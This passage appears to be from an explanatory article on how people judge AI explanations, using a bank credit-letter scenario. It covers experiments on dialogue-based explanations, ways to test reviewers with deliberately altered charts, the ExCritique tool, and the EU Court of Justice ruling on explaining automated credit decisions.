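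Everyone first guessed the incomes of ten people without help, and the two groups did about equally well. They then studied ten cases with explanations, and after that predicted how the model would classify the original ten people. The dialogue group did significantly better (p = 0.004). The published test statistic implies that a randomly chosen member of the dialogue group would outscore a randomly chosen member of the other group about 65% of the time. But the groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought they understood the model, or in how well they predicted its output during the learning stage.

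The result applies to attentive readers. Mindlin and colleagues excluded participants who dropped out, rushed or failed attention checks. They also excluded those who justified their final answers with "Work Life Balance", a random feature the researchers had added that did not affect the predictions.

Within the dialogue group, people who asked more about individual features understood the model better (r = 0.51), though this may be because more engaged people asked more questions. The strongest performers asked especially often what would happen if a single feature changed, but both they and the weakest performers rated the answers to this question as the least useful.

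The software in this experiment did not adapt to readers, because they made the choices themselves. Earlier evidence on adaptive explanations is mixed. Mindlin and colleagues cite one study in which interactive explanations improved understanding but took longer and left people less satisfied, and another in which adaptive explanations did not consistently improve understanding more than fixed ones.

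### Changing the review

The bank can also change how it asks its employees to judge an explanation. One practitioner interviewed by Hossain and colleagues said that what counts as a good explanation "depends on the task that we are trying to accomplish". If the bank first wrote down that Alex's letter should show a rejected applicant what to change, its compliance officer and her colleague would at least judge it by the same purpose. The table lists this step and four others, and shows how far researchers have tested them.

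| Step | What researchers have tested | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Name the intended reader and question in advance | No direct test in the studies discussed here | That reviewers would then agree more |
| Offer "cannot tell from this explanation" as an answer | It revealed out-of-scope inferences in two experiments | Using it to decide which explanations to approve |
| Ask for predictions before ratings | Self-ratings fell after people made predictions and saw their results | That the later ratings are a better guide to quality |
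| Include a deliberately wrong explanation | Researchers used altered charts and heatmaps to test readers | Routine use by organisations |
| Report results by expertise or other traits | It revealed differences that an overall average hid | That organisations would then choose better explanations |

The dialogue experiment gives a good reason to ask for predictions. Readers rated their own understanding equally high with the report and the dialogue, but they made better predictions with the dialogue.

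To include a deliberately wrong explanation, the bank could swap two feature names on some attribution charts and mix these charts with real ones. It would then compare how often each reviewer approves the two kinds:

discrimination = approval rate for real charts − approval rate for altered charts

A hypothetical reviewer who approves 80% of the real charts and 75% of the altered ones likes charts in general but can hardly tell which are faithful. The test needs several altered charts, because a reviewer who rejects half of all charts at random has a 1 in 2 chance of catching a single altered chart but only a 1 in 32 chance of catching all five if there are five. It also needs real charts, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every altered one.

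The bank should include some real charts that look odd because the model does something odd, and some altered charts that look reasonable. Otherwise, reviewers can pass by judging plausibility alone. With this mix, reviewers would need a way to check the charts against the model, such as changing an applicant's values and seeing how the score changes. The bank also has to keep the altered charts out of letters to customers.

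Buçinca and colleagues' experiment shows why breaking results down by job title may not be enough. Two officers with the same job can differ in need for cognition, and so in how much a forcing design helps them. Splitting reviewers into more groups also makes each group's average less precise. With 12 reviewers in three equal groups, each average is based on only four people.

None of these steps solves the problem of reviewing many thousands of explanations. The practitioner who said that a good explanation depends on the task also said that his or her team usually looks at a sample, "which is not very satisfactory". Hossain and colleagues built a tool, ExCritique, that helps people decide where to look in a collection of explanations that a model wrote for its answers to questions about images. It displays three automatic scores for each explanation:

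- the share of its claims about the image that a second model confirms;
- how strongly it supports the chosen answer compared with the alternatives;
- the share of the relevant things in the image that it mentions.

An explanation can score well on the first measure because its claims are all true, but badly on the third because it omits the detail that decides the answer. Reviewers can filter for such conflicts and inspect the image and the evidence behind each score. In a test, 16 AI researchers and practitioners identified more possible problems when using ExCritique than when using a spreadsheet-like display, which is an improvement only if enough of those problems are real. Participants also said they understood the explanations' quality better with ExCritique, though some preferred the simpler display for examining individual cases closely.

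### The applicant's understanding as a legal standard

If two reviewers at the bank disagree about whether Alex's letter is intelligible, European law gives them a person to judge it by. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what people can demand when a computer makes a decision about them. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet Austria assessed her credit automatically. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good.

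The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK needed, among other things, the mathematical formula behind her score and the exact value she received for each factor.

The Court of Justice held that a person can require a company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using their personal data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile. The explanation must give relevant information in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A company cannot avoid the duty to explain by saying that its system is too complicated.

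The standard is whether the data subject, the person whose data the company used, can understand which of her data it used and how. The court derived this standard from the purpose of the right, which is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. A data scientist's approval would therefore not settle whether Alex's letter meets the standard.

The court said, as an example, that it could be enough to tell a person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. A counterfactual explanation or a set of ICE curves could provide this. But the court did not require a particular format, and its example does not fully fit the general rule, because a counterfactual explanation can leave out data that the system used heavily.

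The standard also requires the explanation to be true, because it must describe what the company "actually applied". CK's case shows that an applicant could understand every word of an explanation and still be misled about the decision. CIPL (2024), a data policy think tank, reports that the court's Advocate General, who advises it before it rules, wanted the information to be complete enough for the person to verify its accuracy. He did not think companies had to disclose technical details that the person could not understand. The court's formal answer does not include his verification test.

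Companies may object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must give the protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot impose a general rule that excludes access to trade secrets.

The right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The court did not say how a company should find out whether an applicant has understood. The bank could show its letter to people who have been refused credit and ask them which of their data counted and how, but the judgment does not require this.
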